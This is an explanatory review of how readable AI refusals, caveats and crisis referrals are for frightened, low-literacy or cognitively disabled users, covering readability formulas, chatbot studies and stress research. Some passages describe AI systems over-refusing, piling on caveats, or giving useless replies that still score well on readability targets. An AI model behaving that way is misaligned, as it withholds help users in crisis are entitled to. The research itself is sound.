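# Readability and Cognitive Load of AI Refusals and Safety Messages for Stressed Users

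## What AI safety messages are and what reading them requires

AI safety messages are the refusals, warnings, and referrals to helplines or emergency services that AI systems show users to prevent harm. The reader may be frightened, in pain, or suicidal, may read poorly, or may have a cognitive disability. Research on readability and cognitive load is relevant to whether such a person can understand the message and act on it.

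### Three kinds of message in one reply

An invented example shows what is at stake. Rosa has had a toothache for three days. At one in the morning she has lost count of her painkillers, she feels sick, and she types to a chatbot: "think i took too many painkillers, feel sick, can i take more, cant do this anymore." The chatbot replies: "I'm unable to provide dosing guidance where recommended limits may have been exceeded. Nausea has many possible causes, a number of which are not serious; however, this information is general in nature and is not a substitute for individualized assessment by a qualified healthcare professional. If you are experiencing thoughts of self-harm or a medical emergency, please contact your local emergency services or call or text 988." (988 is the US suicide and crisis line.)

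The sentence about dosing is a refusal, meaning that the model declines all or part of what the user asked. It is a hard refusal because the model declines openly. In a soft refusal, the model redirects the user or answers only in general terms without openly declining. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, defines refusal from the user's side, as any failure by the model, open or not, to engage with a request in the way the context led the user to expect.

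The words after "however" are a caveat, which is a warning or limit attached to an answer. The sentence with the phone number is a crisis message, which directs a person at risk to urgent human help. Some apps show crisis messages in a separate panel.

AI companies publish rules for how their models should refuse requests and give safety warnings. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, approves a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" for a user who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen. It marks the same sentence as a violation when a user asks for the contact details of a company's employees to propose a partnership. The approved reply in that case withholds the private data and offers another way to start the conversation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave,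 asks the model always to tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and always to refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk. It also counts excessive warnings and caveats as a fault.

Rosa's reply does fairly well by these rules. It admits that it is declining, and it names an emergency service. Researchers also often judge replies by their contents. *DistressBench* (2026) tests 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, using 6,901 criteria written by clinicians and crisis counselors. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still left out at least one step or service that the clinicians wanted. This is useful to know, but a reply could meet all the criteria without any distressed person ever having read it, so meeting them doesn't show that a reader like Rosa could follow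 it.

### From message to action

For the message to work, Rosa has to notice it, decode the words, grasp the meaning, see that it applies to her, decide what to do, and do it. Sequences like this come from research on warnings. Conzola and Wogalter's *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (2001) traces a warning from attention through comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behavior, and notes that the process can stop at any stage. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* builds on the same model to analyze on-screen security alerts. Neither paper is about chatbots, but the same kinds of failure are easy to find in Rosa's case.

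A stressed user who asks a yes-or-no question may read "I'm unable" and close the app before reaching the phone number at the bottom. According to Cranor, a message has to catch people's attention and then hold it long enough for them to take it in. Repetition makes both harder, because people stop noticing what they see often. One eye-tracking study that Cranor cites found that most users did not even look for the lock icon that marks a secure website. Someone who sees "not a substitute for" under every health answer may learn to skip whatever follows it.

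If she keeps reading, she has to decode "exceeded" and "individualized assessment", which may be too hard for a weak reader. Even a strong reader can miss that she may have poisoned herself, because it isn't stated plainly in the reply. She may even take the remark about nausea as reassurance. A reader who understands the danger may still not know what to do about it, and Cranor concludes that a good warning should include specific instructions for avoiding the hazard.

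Readers also need to recognize that a safety message applies to them. Rosa meant the toothache when she wrote that she couldn't do this anymore. She sees "thoughts of self-harm", concludes that the sentence is for suicidal people, and skips over "a medical emergency" a few words later. In disaster research, *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) also separates understanding the literal words of a warning from perceiving a threat to oneself.

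Even a reader who gets this far may decide not to call. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and 26 percent said they had not wanted to burden another person. One wrote that ChatGPT "took the least amount of effort." Crisis messages therefore direct some people to the human contact they were using the chatbot to avoid.

Users can also fail to act on a message for practical reasons. The phrase "your local emergency services" doesn't include a number, so Rosa has to know it or look it up. One man Tang and colleagues interviewed said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center, which he could reach if the bus was running.

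Cranor notes that people sometimes skip or repeat these steps. She offers the framework as a checklist for finding weak points and does not claim that it describes how the mind works. Rosa might read the reply three times, or she might call 911 when she sees the word "emergency", without understanding the rest.

### Working memory and cognitive load

Several of these failures stem from the limits of working memory, the small amount of information that a person can hold and use at one moment. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, observes that people easily repeat a sentence of four to six words after a second but begin to struggle when the sentence becomes long and convoluted. In two experiments on this limit, participants memorized short and long lists of words and then had to identify one word chosen at random. They made more errors on longer lists, usually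 by picking another word from the same list and very rarely by picking one that had not been on it. They still remembered the words but had lost track of which belonged where. If the same holds for ordinary prose, Rosa could look up from the screen remembering "professional", "emergency" and "988" but not which of them was for the tablets.

Researchers disagree about how much working memory can hold, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* treats both the definition and the measurement of the limit as unsettled. The traditional figure is seven items, give or take two, which *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues, 2026) still gives as typical for new information. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes work by Chen and Cowan in which people recalled only about three chunks when they could not silently rehearse them. A chunk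 is whatever memory treats as one unit, such as a pair of words learned together. Three chunks looks like the safer guide for a message to someone in a panic, who is unlikely to rehearse it, though the figure comes from memory tests with lists of words. The number of chunks also depends on familiarity. For most Americans 911 is a single chunk, while a ten-digit helpline number they have never seen is several.

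Cognitive load is the demand that a task or text places on working memory. Cognitive load theory, which educational researchers developed to improve teaching, divides it into two parts. Intrinsic load comes from the matter itself. It depends on how many pieces of information a person has to handle at once and how far each depends on the others, and also on what the person already knows. Extraneous load comes from presentation. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* describes the two as additive. (Some accounts add a third kind, germane load, for the resources a person devotes to the matter itself. The same work quotes Kalyuga's objection that this is hard to tell apart from intrinsic load and may be redundant.)

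Rosa's question has a high intrinsic load. To judge whether another tablet is safe, she would have to combine the tablets' strength, how many she took and over how many hours, and what else she has taken. Better wording cannot make that calculation simple, but the reply can spare her from doing it by telling her to take no more and to call someone who can.

The rest of her difficulty is extraneous. The instruction she most needs comes last, after a 32-word sentence about nausea, and it depends on a condition that she has to apply to herself. The reply also sends her to three places without saying which suits her case. Darejeh and colleagues list redundant material and split attention as two other common sources of extraneous load in interfaces. Split attention occurs when people have to piece together information from separate parts of a screen, as Rosa would if the phone number were in a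 different panel from the text that explained it.

A reply with less extraneous load might read: "I can't tell you that more is safe. Don't take any more. You may have taken a dangerous amount. Call 911 now." This example is also invented, and it leaves out 988, which would be a bad omission if Rosa did mean that she wanted to die. Safety messages are long partly because the system cannot determine which danger the user is in.

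The same wording does not place an equal cognitive load on every reader. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, cite research showing that explanations that help novices can be redundant or even a hindrance for people who know the subject. They argue that comprehensibility depends on the user and the task as well as the text. They also note a demand specific to chat, where users must follow the reply, remember the conversation so far, and work out what to ask next. Their data, more than 84,000 conversations about money and health, include no direct measure of cognitive load. Cognitive load theory was developed around learning, and the 87 experiments that Darejeh and colleagues reviewed dealt with software interfaces, commonly websites, virtual reality and productivity tools. Applying the theory to crisis messages is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable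 one.

### Readability and comprehension

Readability is how easy a text is to read. *Readability Metrics in Patient Education* quotes George Klare's classic definition, which ties ease of understanding to "the style of writing", so readability is a property of the text. Comprehension is what a reader has understood, and it shows only when the reader answers a question about the message, retells it or acts on it correctly. The reply to Rosa is as readable at one in the morning as at noon, but how much of it she understands may well differ.

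A readability score is therefore a prediction about readers, and formulas differ in the level of comprehension they predict. According to *Multiple Automated Health Literacy Assessments of Written Health Information*, a reader at grade 8, the eighth year of US schooling, should answer every comprehension question correctly on a text that the SMOG formula scores at grade 8. The corresponding figure for the Flesch Reading Ease formula is 75 percent. For the widely used Flesch-Kincaid formula, it is 35 percent on a test in which readers fill in missing words.

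Researchers have to test readers to measure comprehension. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) had a Google AI model simplify 31 passages on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. They then gave 4,563 people the original passages, the simplified ones or both, with multiple-choice questions. Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3 to 48.2 percent, with a much larger gain of 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles. Readers of the simplified versions still got more than half the questions wrong, even though they were adults who used English as their main language and were answering a survey with nothing at stake. They also felt more confident than readers of the originals, including in biology and in literature and philosophy, which Guidroz and colleagues do not list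 among the subjects where accuracy improved. This is a reason not to rely on asking people whether a message was clear.

To measure reading effort, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, recorded the eye movements of 638 adults as they read news articles in original and simplified versions. Simplification cut reading time by 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for second-language readers. Readability formulas, and AI models asked to score the same texts, poorly predicted how easily people read them. A good readability score is therefore weak evidence that a tired or frightened person will get through a safety message without trouble.

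### Three groups of readers

Three groups are especially likely to struggle with a reply like Rosa's. The first is people under acute stress, a short-term bodily and mental response to a present threat or pressure. The second is people with low literacy, who have trouble with written text even when calm. The third is people with cognitive disabilities, such as an intellectual disability or the effects of a brain injury, who may find it hard to remember, concentrate or reason through several steps.

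The groups overlap because people who read poorly or have a disability can also be frightened, and a crisis makes this more likely. One woman whom Tang and colleagues interviewed had a disability and used chatbots to save her limited energy. After a parent died in an accident, her conversations with ChatGPT became very personal. A message designed for disabled users or for users in distress would have to work for someone like her, who is both.

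Few studies have looked at how any of these readers cope with AI safety messages. Tang and colleagues describe people's experience of refusals as underexamined, and their own study is small. They surveyed 32 chatbot users, 13 of whom had met a refusal while seeking support, and interviewed six users at length. They asked what refusals felt like and what people did next, but did not set out to test comprehension. Studies of text simplification with disabled readers are not much larger. Guidroz and colleagues list an earlier study that tested German texts with 18 people with intellectual disabilities and another that tested Spanish texts with 23 people with dyslexia.

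Much of the relevant evidence comes from medicine, emergency instructions, public warnings and computer security. Applying it to chatbots requires some care, because a medicine label or flood warning uses the same words for everyone, while a chatbot writes its reply for one person, who was expecting an answer and can ask again if the reply makes no sense.

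## Readability formulas and how chatbot replies score on them

A readability formula turns counts of sentences, words and syllables into one number. Researchers can use it to score hundreds of chatbot replies in an afternoon without testing them on readers. Most published evidence on how hard these replies are to read consists of such scores.

### How the formulas work

The two best-known formulas carry the name of Rudolf Flesch, who published the first in 1948:

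Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Both formulas use the same two averages. Words divided by sentences gives the average sentence length, a rough stand-in for complicated grammar. Syllables divided by words gives the average word length, a rough stand-in for difficult vocabulary. The multipliers weight the two averages, and the constants (206.835 and 15.59) shift the result onto the intended scale. Gruteke Klein and colleagues explain that researchers found these numbers by regression, looking for the weights that best reproduced native English speakers' results on comprehension tests.

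Reading Ease runs from about 0 to 100, and higher scores mean easier text. *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity* lists the usual bands: 80 to 90 corresponds to grade 6, 60 to 70 to grades 8 and 9, 30 to 50 to college, and below 30 to college graduate. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which *AI Chatbots in Pediatric Orthopedics* traces to work for the US Navy, gives a school grade directly. One more word per sentence raises the grade by 0.39, and one more syllable in every ten words raises it by 1.18.

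SMOG, short for Simple Measure of Gobbledygook, dates from 1969. It ignores short words and counts only polysyllables, meaning words of three or more syllables:

SMOG grade = 1.0430 × √(polysyllables × 30 ÷ sentences) + 3.1291

The method requires a sample of thirty sentences, and the term containing the 30 scales samples of other lengths to match. Because of the square root, each additional long word raises the score slightly less than the one before. The Coleman-Liau index, also common in chatbot studies, uses letters per word where Flesch-Kincaid uses syllables per word.

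### Scoring two crisis messages

Suppose that a user has told a chatbot that they want to die. Here are two invented replies.

"I'm sorry you're feeling this way. I can't give you the help you need. I encourage you to consider contacting a mental health professional or an emergency service right away."

B: "I want you to be safe. Call or text 988 now. A person will answer."

Message A has 28 words, 3 sentences and 56 syllables, so it averages 9.33 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 9.33 + 11.8 × 2 − 15.59, or about 11.7. Message B has 15 words, 3 sentences and 19 syllables, if the reader says 988 as "nine eight eight". It averages 5 words per sentence and 1.27 syllables per word, which gives a grade of about 1.3.

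| Formula | A | B, with 988 as three syllables | B, with 988 as one syllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 28 | 95 | 106 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 11.7 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| SMOG grade | 12.5 | 6.4 | 3.1 |

The formulas rank the two messages in a sensible order. Word length accounts for about 8.7 of the 10.3 grades between them on Flesch-Kincaid, and it is hard to imagine a reader finding "experiencing" and "assistance" easier than "safe" and "call". The exact scores are much less trustworthy. The two Flesch formulas use the same counts, yet message A's Reading Ease of 28 corresponds to the level of a college graduate, while its Flesch-Kincaid grade of 11.7 corresponds to that of a pupil near the end of high school.

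The last column of the table shows how unstable the scores of short messages are. A program that finds syllables by looking for vowels finds none in "988" and may count it as one syllable. This lowers B's score by about 1.6 grades on Flesch-Kincaid and 3.3 on SMOG, and produces a school grade below zero. Message A's score is not much more stable, dropping by 1.7 grades if "now" replaces "immediately". Each syllable in B adds 0.8 of a grade, compared with about 0.05 in a 250-word answer. Formula scores are least stable for short texts, and safety messages are often only a few sentences long.

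Other changes that would matter a great deal to the reader don't affect the score. B still scores at grade 1.3 when the words in each sentence are reversed ("Safe be to you want I. Now 988 text or call. Answer will person a") or when the number is wrong (998 instead of 988).

Unlike Message A, Message B doesn't say openly that the model won't help, so the user may wait for an answer that isn't coming. B still gets the better score, but a writer can state the refusal without worsening the score, provided that the words are short. If B also said "I can't help with this myself", its grade would fall slightly, to 1.1.

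### Scores on health questions

The American Medical Association and the US National Institutes of Health recommend writing patient material at a sixth-grade reading level. Researchers commonly convert this into threshold scores on readability formulas. Hu, Lin and Lin (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model–generated information in diabetes health patient education*, give the thresholds as a Reading Ease of at least 80 and a grade below 6 on the other formulas. Only 6 of the 21 diabetes studies they reviewed measured readability.

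Chatbot replies rarely meet the recommended reading level. In July 2025, Alabdalhussein, Al-Khafaji and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models vs. Professional Resources for Post-Treatment Quality-of-Life Questions*, asked three chatbots 14 questions about life after head and neck cancer, each in a new conversation. They compared the replies with matching text from two patient information sites, Macmillan Cancer Support in the UK and CURE Today in the US. The professional text averaged grade 6.9, compared with 9.0 for ChatGPT-4o, 11.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.0 for Claude Sonnet 4. This comparison is useful because it shows that human writers can cover the same topic at close to the recommended level.

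Newer models still write above a sixth-grade reading level. On August 3, 2026, Ying, Zeng and colleagues entered 11 common searches about a wrist injury into ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity (*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, 2026). Median Flesch-Kincaid grades ranged from 8.1 for ChatGPT to 11.2 for Gemini. None of the 44 answers was easy enough to meet the sixth-grade mark on any of six readability formulas.

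Answers about mental health, which are closer to the subject of safety messages, score no better. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) tested three systems on patients' questions about psychiatry. The average reading grade was 8.8 for ChatGPT, 11.2 for MIND and 11.8 for OpenEvidence. In *Assessing large language model responses to pediatric depression FAQs*, Jiao, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked 15 questions about depression in children. The answers averaged grade 9.7 for DeepSeek 3.1V, 10.5 for ChatGPT-5 and 10.7 for Copilot. If these grades measure difficulty accurately, a worried parent with a weak grasp of written English would struggle with answers from any of these systems.

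Ranking companies by such figures would be a mistake. Claude wrote the hardest text in the head and neck cancer study, but its answers about heart attacks scored as significantly easier than ChatGPT's on two of the six formulas in *Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education*. Trends over time are also hard to judge. *Large language models and child mortality* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average grade of 12.4 for 100 answers about serious childhood illnesses from four chatbots available in September 2024. That is higher than most of the later figures, but the questions also differed.

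The scores measure what chatbots write by default, and they can write more simply when prompted. *Readability and Information Quality in Cancer Information*, an analysis from the winter of 2023–24, compared prompted and unprompted answers about cancer. Prompting raised the median Reading Ease of a free chatbot's answers from 52.6 to 71.6 and of a paid chatbot's from 62.5 to 75.6. The free chatbot's prompted answers still averaged grade 9.5, and a user in a crisis is unlikely to think of asking for shorter words.

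The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of chatbot. In Ying and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's answers had a median grade of 8.1 on Flesch-Kincaid and 11.4 on Coleman-Liau, while Copilot's had 11.1 and 15.9. *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, which compares eight models, reports a wider gap. On one group of questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers had the best scores, averaging grade 8.6 on SMOG, 11.3 on Flesch-Kincaid and 15.4 on Coleman-Liau. SMOG gave the lowest grade even though it should be stricter than Flesch-Kincaid, since it predicts full comprehension and Flesch-Kincaid predicts much less. A company could report that the same text suits a 14-year-old or a college student, depending on which formula it used.

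### The missing scores for refusals and crisis messages

These studies all scored answers in which the chatbot did what the user asked. No study appears to have published readability scores for AI refusals. Research on refusals has instead looked at how models decline. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies refusals, found that 90 percent were explicit and only 3 percent began with an explanation to soften the refusal. Blunt refusals may well score as easy to read. "Sorry, I can't help with that" scores at grade 0.5. OpenAI's rules approve that sentence for one request and count it as a violation for another, but its readability grade doesn't change.

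The nearest thing to a readability score for crisis replies comes from Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation*. They had GPT-4o reply to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts and compared its replies with comments by other forum members. The AI replies averaged 7.9 on the Coleman-Liau index, where a higher score means harder text, and the human comments averaged 2.3. The paper describes the AI replies as having "higher readability", but the scores mean they were harder to read. They were also more than four times as long, at 235 words against 55. Message A scores 14.4 on the same index, which suggests that a stiff, formal crisis message can be much harder to read than GPT-4o's supportive replies.

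When the researchers in this study gave GPT-4o more information about the poster's risk factors and about what makes a reply supportive, the index fell to 6.5 but the average length rose to 324 words. Readability formulas use averages, so they don't measure the total length of a reply, though a person in distress might well have preferred a shorter one. The human comments were not a model to copy either, since one forum member responded to a high-risk post by agreeing that life is not worth it.

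### Do the scores predict how people read?

Researchers have tested the formulas against two kinds of human evidence, opinions about how hard a text is and measurements of people reading it.

Evidence on whether the formulas match readers' opinions is mixed. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared them with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The ratings had a correlation of 0.16 with the Flesch-Kincaid grade and 0.36 with Coleman-Liau, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. AI models asked to judge the same summaries reached up to 0.56. One summary explained acute respiratory distress syndrome as "a very serious lung disease". Raters gave it 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, but most of the formulas put it at college level or higher, because they penalize the long name and don't account for the explanation. A safety message that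 names a drug and then explains it in plain words would have the same problem.

In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on five collections of English texts. The traditional formulas had weak to moderate correlations with human judgments, and on four of the five collections a simple count, such as the number of difficult words, did as well or better. Scores from AI models matched human judgments best. Belem and colleagues also examined the reasons raters gave for 90 of their judgments. Raters mentioned vocabulary most often, which supports the formulas, but they also mentioned examples, analogies and whether a topic belonged in elementary school or college, which syllable counts can't measure.

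Ratings also have a weakness, particularly when experts give them. In Yang and colleagues' study, pediatricians gave the grade-12 answers about childhood illness a median of 4 out of 5 for comprehensibility. In Alabdalhussein and colleagues' study, reviewers using a checklist found the professional and chatbot texts about equally understandable. These results could mean that the formulas exaggerate the difficulty, or that doctors are poor judges of what other people find hard. Neither study asked patients.

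Measuring how people read avoids this problem, and the formulas predict those measurements poorly. An eye-tracking study by Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared the change in each news passage's readability score after simplification with the changes in reading time, skipped words and backward glances. The correlations were low for traditional formulas, for two commercial systems that schools use, and for models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. So model judges seem to predict what people will say about a text better than how easily they will read it.

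The formulas did better when the researchers compared passages on different subjects than when they compared two wordings of the same passage, so some of their apparent success seems to come from differences in topic. This matters for safety messages because someone choosing between two versions is comparing wordings of roughly the same content.

The best predictor overall was surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is given the words before it. A language model can calculate it. Surprisal depends on word order, so it would generally be higher for the scrambled version of B than for the original.

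This study can settle only so much. It measures reading ease, but the formulas' inventors fitted them to comprehension, and a person can read a text slowly and still understand it. Gruteke Klein and colleagues present reading ease as a complement to other evidence. Their readers were adults reading news, and they say that people with reading and cognitive impairments still need to be tested. Still, the study probably offers the kind of data Flesch wanted in 1948, when he wrote that data on how easily adults read would be far better than schoolchildren's test results, but that nobody had collected any.

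### Lists, fragments and other languages

Chatbots often answer in bullet points, which complicates scoring because readability formulas depend on sentence length. For example, a list might contain the items "Call 911", "Stay with them" and "Unlock the front door". If the software treats each line as a sentence, the average length is 3 words. If it splits sentences only at full stops, it counts one sentence of 9 words, and the grade rises by 2.3. Researchers handle this differently. Alabdalhussein and colleagues turned bullet points into complete sentences before scoring, while Ying and colleagues removed the bullets and left the wording alone. *AI Chatbots in Pediatric Orthopedics* describes pasting each full answer unchanged into an online calculator. Small differences between the grades in different studies may therefore reflect how the text was prepared. Ying and colleagues also caution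 that 34 of their 44 answers had fewer than the thirty sentences SMOG assumes.

Text written in fragments can score as difficult despite its short sentences. In *Assessing the power of AI*, Sivaramakrishnan, Almuqahwi and colleagues (2025) had four models write dental handouts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's guide to brushing teeth averaged only 4.3 words per sentence, which should make it very easy, but its Reading Ease was 41.7, or college level. That score implies an average of about 1.9 syllables per word, almost as many as message A, probably because clipped instructions leave out small words such as "the", "of" and "you", leaving mostly longer nouns and verbs. Five dental professionals gave this guide 75 percent for understandability, above the usual pass mark of 70. The same model's instructions for a knocked-out tooth, an emergency, had a much better Reading Ease of 74 but missed that mark,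 so the professionals' ratings put the two texts in the opposite order from their Reading Ease scores.

The English weights have no clear meaning in other languages. Turkish, for example, builds long words out of suffixes. "Evlerinizden" is one word of five syllables, while its English equivalent, "from your houses", is three words with four syllables in total. A formula that penalizes syllables per word will therefore rate ordinary Turkish as very hard. *Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use* (Rakap, Gulboy and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless used the Flesch-Kincaid grade to measure the readability of answers in both English and Turkish. One of the studies in Hu and colleagues' review used a formula made for Turkish. *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots*, on postpartum depression, restricts its readability scores to English answers.

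Chinese needs different readability tools because it is written without spaces between words and each character is normally one syllable. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education*, used software built for Chinese to score answers that five models gave in August 2026 to 30 questions about a chest deformity. Median grades ran from 5.5 to 7.0. These grades can't be compared directly with the much higher English ones, because the researchers had told the models to write clearly and stay within 300 characters, and a Chinese grade of 6 is not the same measurement as an American one. *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines* also reports English answers at college level and Chinese answers at about junior high school level. These results don't establish that chatbots are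 easier to understand in Chinese, but they do mean that a company can't use an English score to judge how its crisis message reads in translation.

### What the formulas are good for

The case for formulas is mainly practical. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, as Belem and colleagues acknowledge, and automated measures are quicker and cheaper. Model judges agree with people better than formulas do, but they cost more to run and their scores are harder to explain. Anyone can check a Flesch-Kincaid grade by hand and see which words raised it.

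Some researchers go further and call the formula valid. Rakap and colleagues credit it with "strong validity in predicting text difficulty and reader comprehension", and *AI Chatbots in Pediatric Orthopedics* makes a similar claim. This fairly describes why the formula became popular, since its inventors fit it to comprehension tests, but the claim doesn't extend to a three-sentence message read on a phone by someone in a panic.

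Readability formulas are defensible for the more modest task of screening. A company could score all its standard safety messages and a large sample of live replies, then have a person review everything above about grade 8. This would flag Message A, and an editor would quickly find "experiencing", "assistance" and "immediately". Some flagged texts would be fine, like the summary that explained its medical term, but assuming that every text below the cutoff is clear would be a more serious mistake. Formulas are also reasonably safe for comparing average scores across many replies to the same questions, using the same software and handling of lists, as in the head and neck cancer study.

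Readability formulas work much less well as targets. Cachola and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people can easily improve a score with changes that hardly help the reader. The same danger arises when developers train a model to score well. *RephQA* (2025), a study of readability in answers to public health questions, describes a training method that needed a separate check for useless replies. The instructions for that check give "I do not have enough information" as an example of a reply to reject. That sentence has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6.4, lower than the average of 6.9 for the professional text in the head and neck cancer study.

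## How acute stress affects comprehension

Readability formulas can't measure how much people understand under stress. Psychologists study the effects of stress by putting volunteers through something unpleasant and then testing them. These experiments have not used AI safety messages, and few involve reading, so applying their results to someone like Rosa requires several inferences.

### The stress response and how laboratories produce it

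The body reacts to a threat in two waves, according to Mikneviciute, Ballhausen and colleagues (2022), in *Does older adults' cognition particularly suffer from stress?* The "fight-or-flight" response quickly releases adrenaline and related chemicals into the blood, and a slower response releases the hormone cortisol. Cortisol can enter the brain, where it acts on the prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory, and the hippocampus, which is crucial for remembering events. These responses help people cope with danger. One common theory is that stress also steers limited mental resources toward the threat and away from everything else.

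The standard way to cause stress in a laboratory is the Trier Social Stress Test, a staged job interview. *Acute stress negatively impacts on-task behavior and lecture comprehension* (Morava, Shirzad and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version. Researchers tell participants that they must explain to two judges why they would be a good candidate for their ideal job. They also say that experts in public speaking will review the video, but the camera is a dummy. Participants prepare alone for ten minutes and speak for five. They then spend another five minutes counting down from 1,022 in steps of 13, starting over after each mistake.

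In *Smelling the romantic partner's natural body odor increases psychological and autonomic*, which used a similar procedure, the judges wore white lab coats, kept neutral expressions and gave no feedback. The paper attributes the stress mainly to the threat of being judged and the lack of control. To confirm that the test caused stress, researchers measure heart rate, cortisol in saliva and self-reported anxiety, and compare the stressed group with people who rested or did an easy task.

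### Small average effects on thinking

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined the results of 51 experiments on 2,486 people in a meta-analysis. It covered working memory, cognitive flexibility (switching between rules or ways of thinking) and inhibition (holding back a habitual response or ignoring a distraction). It measured the effect of stress with Hedges' g, which is the difference between the stressed and unstressed groups in standard deviations. Negative values mean that the stressed group did worse.

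| Ability | Effect of stress (g) | Where the average stressed person would rank among 100 unstressed people, counting from the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, all tasks | −0.20 | 42nd |
| Working memory, high load | −0.30 | 38th |
| Working memory, lower load | −0.05 | 48th |
| Cognitive flexibility | −0.30 | 38th |
| Inhibition, all tasks | −0.08 | 47th |
| Holding back a response | +0.30 | 62nd |
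| Ignoring distractions | −0.21 | 42nd |

The ranks are based on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, with an average unstressed person ranked 50th. Stress lowers the average person's rank by less than many people would expect. Its effects on working memory under lower load and on inhibition as a whole are too small to distinguish from zero. The result for flexibility is less certain than the result for working memory because it comes from only six experiments with 280 people.

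The averages may understate how much stress can impair working memory. The impairment was larger in experiments that used harsher stressors and in those that better controlled for factors such as illness, medication and smoking. For the best-controlled experiments with high-load tasks, Shields and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.52, which would put the average stressed person at about the 30th percentile of unstressed people. In a later reply to critics, Shields and Yonelinas (2018) agreed that the field needs more rigor and cited this pattern as a reason.

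"High load" in the meta-analysis means demanding tasks such as the three-back, in which people see or hear a series of items and must say whether each one matches the item three places earlier. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, gave easier versions to 42 young airplane pilots, half of whom had first gone through a Trier test adapted to aviation. Stress did not measurably impair performance at any load, though the researchers had expected it to do the most harm at the highest. The stressed group was slightly more accurate, at 95 percent against 92, when comparing each digit with the one just before it. The groups did not differ on an easier task or on a two-back task.

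The pilots' advantage under stress is uncertain, because it was not statistically significant on a second measure of accuracy. Pilots may also be unusually good at performing under pressure. Still, their results don't contradict the meta-analysis, whose criteria would put even the two-back task in the lower-load category. Both sets of results suggest that stress has little effect when people have only one or two things to keep track of.

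### The dispute over inhibition

Rosa needs both kinds of inhibition. She has to stop herself from taking another tablet and look past the remark about nausea to find the phone number. Shields and colleagues concluded that stress makes people better at holding back a response but worse at ignoring distractions.

In a commentary, Dang (2017) argued that *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* misclassified some tasks. Several experiments it counted as tests of distraction only asked people to repeat a list of items in order, which Dang regards as a test of memory. Four others asked people to press a key for every digit except one, which Dang argued obviously requires holding back a response. When Dang moved those four into the group of experiments on holding back responses, the apparent benefit of stress in that group shrank from 0.30 to 0.06 and was no longer distinguishable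 from zero. Only four experiments on distraction remained, too few to draw a conclusion.

Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the original sorting of the tasks. Earlier research had linked the list task mainly to attention, and performance on the key-pressing task correlates with performance on other tests of sustained attention. Shields also showed that stress affected the key-pressing task (−0.29) much as it affected the other distraction tasks (−0.18). This last argument is partly circular because it uses the effects of stress to sort the tasks meant to measure them. Shields agreed with Dang that the question remains open. The evidence therefore does not establish that a frightened reader will be better at resisting a dangerous impulse or worse at filtering out clutter.

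Dang's reanalysis also covered five experiments in which people repeated a list in order, and stress had no clear effect on this task (−0.06). Dang suggests that stress may impair people's ability to work with information while leaving simple storage intact. If this is right, Rosa could probably remember "988" long enough to dial it, but she might struggle to work out whether another tablet was safe.

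In the same reply, Shields notes that the meta-analysis left out tasks that depend mainly on some other ability, such as reading comprehension. So the best-known summary of stress and thinking contains no direct evidence on reading.

### Lectures, picture stories and reading

Morava and colleagues used a task closer to everyday comprehension. Twenty young adults took the Trier test while 20 others rested, then all 40 watched a 20-minute video lecture about food-borne illness and answered 15 questions on it. The stressed group got 60 percent right and the rested group 72 percent. The gap of nearly two questions is about 0.8 standard deviations, roughly four times the average effect on working memory in the meta-analysis. With so few participants, the true effect could easily be much smaller or larger.

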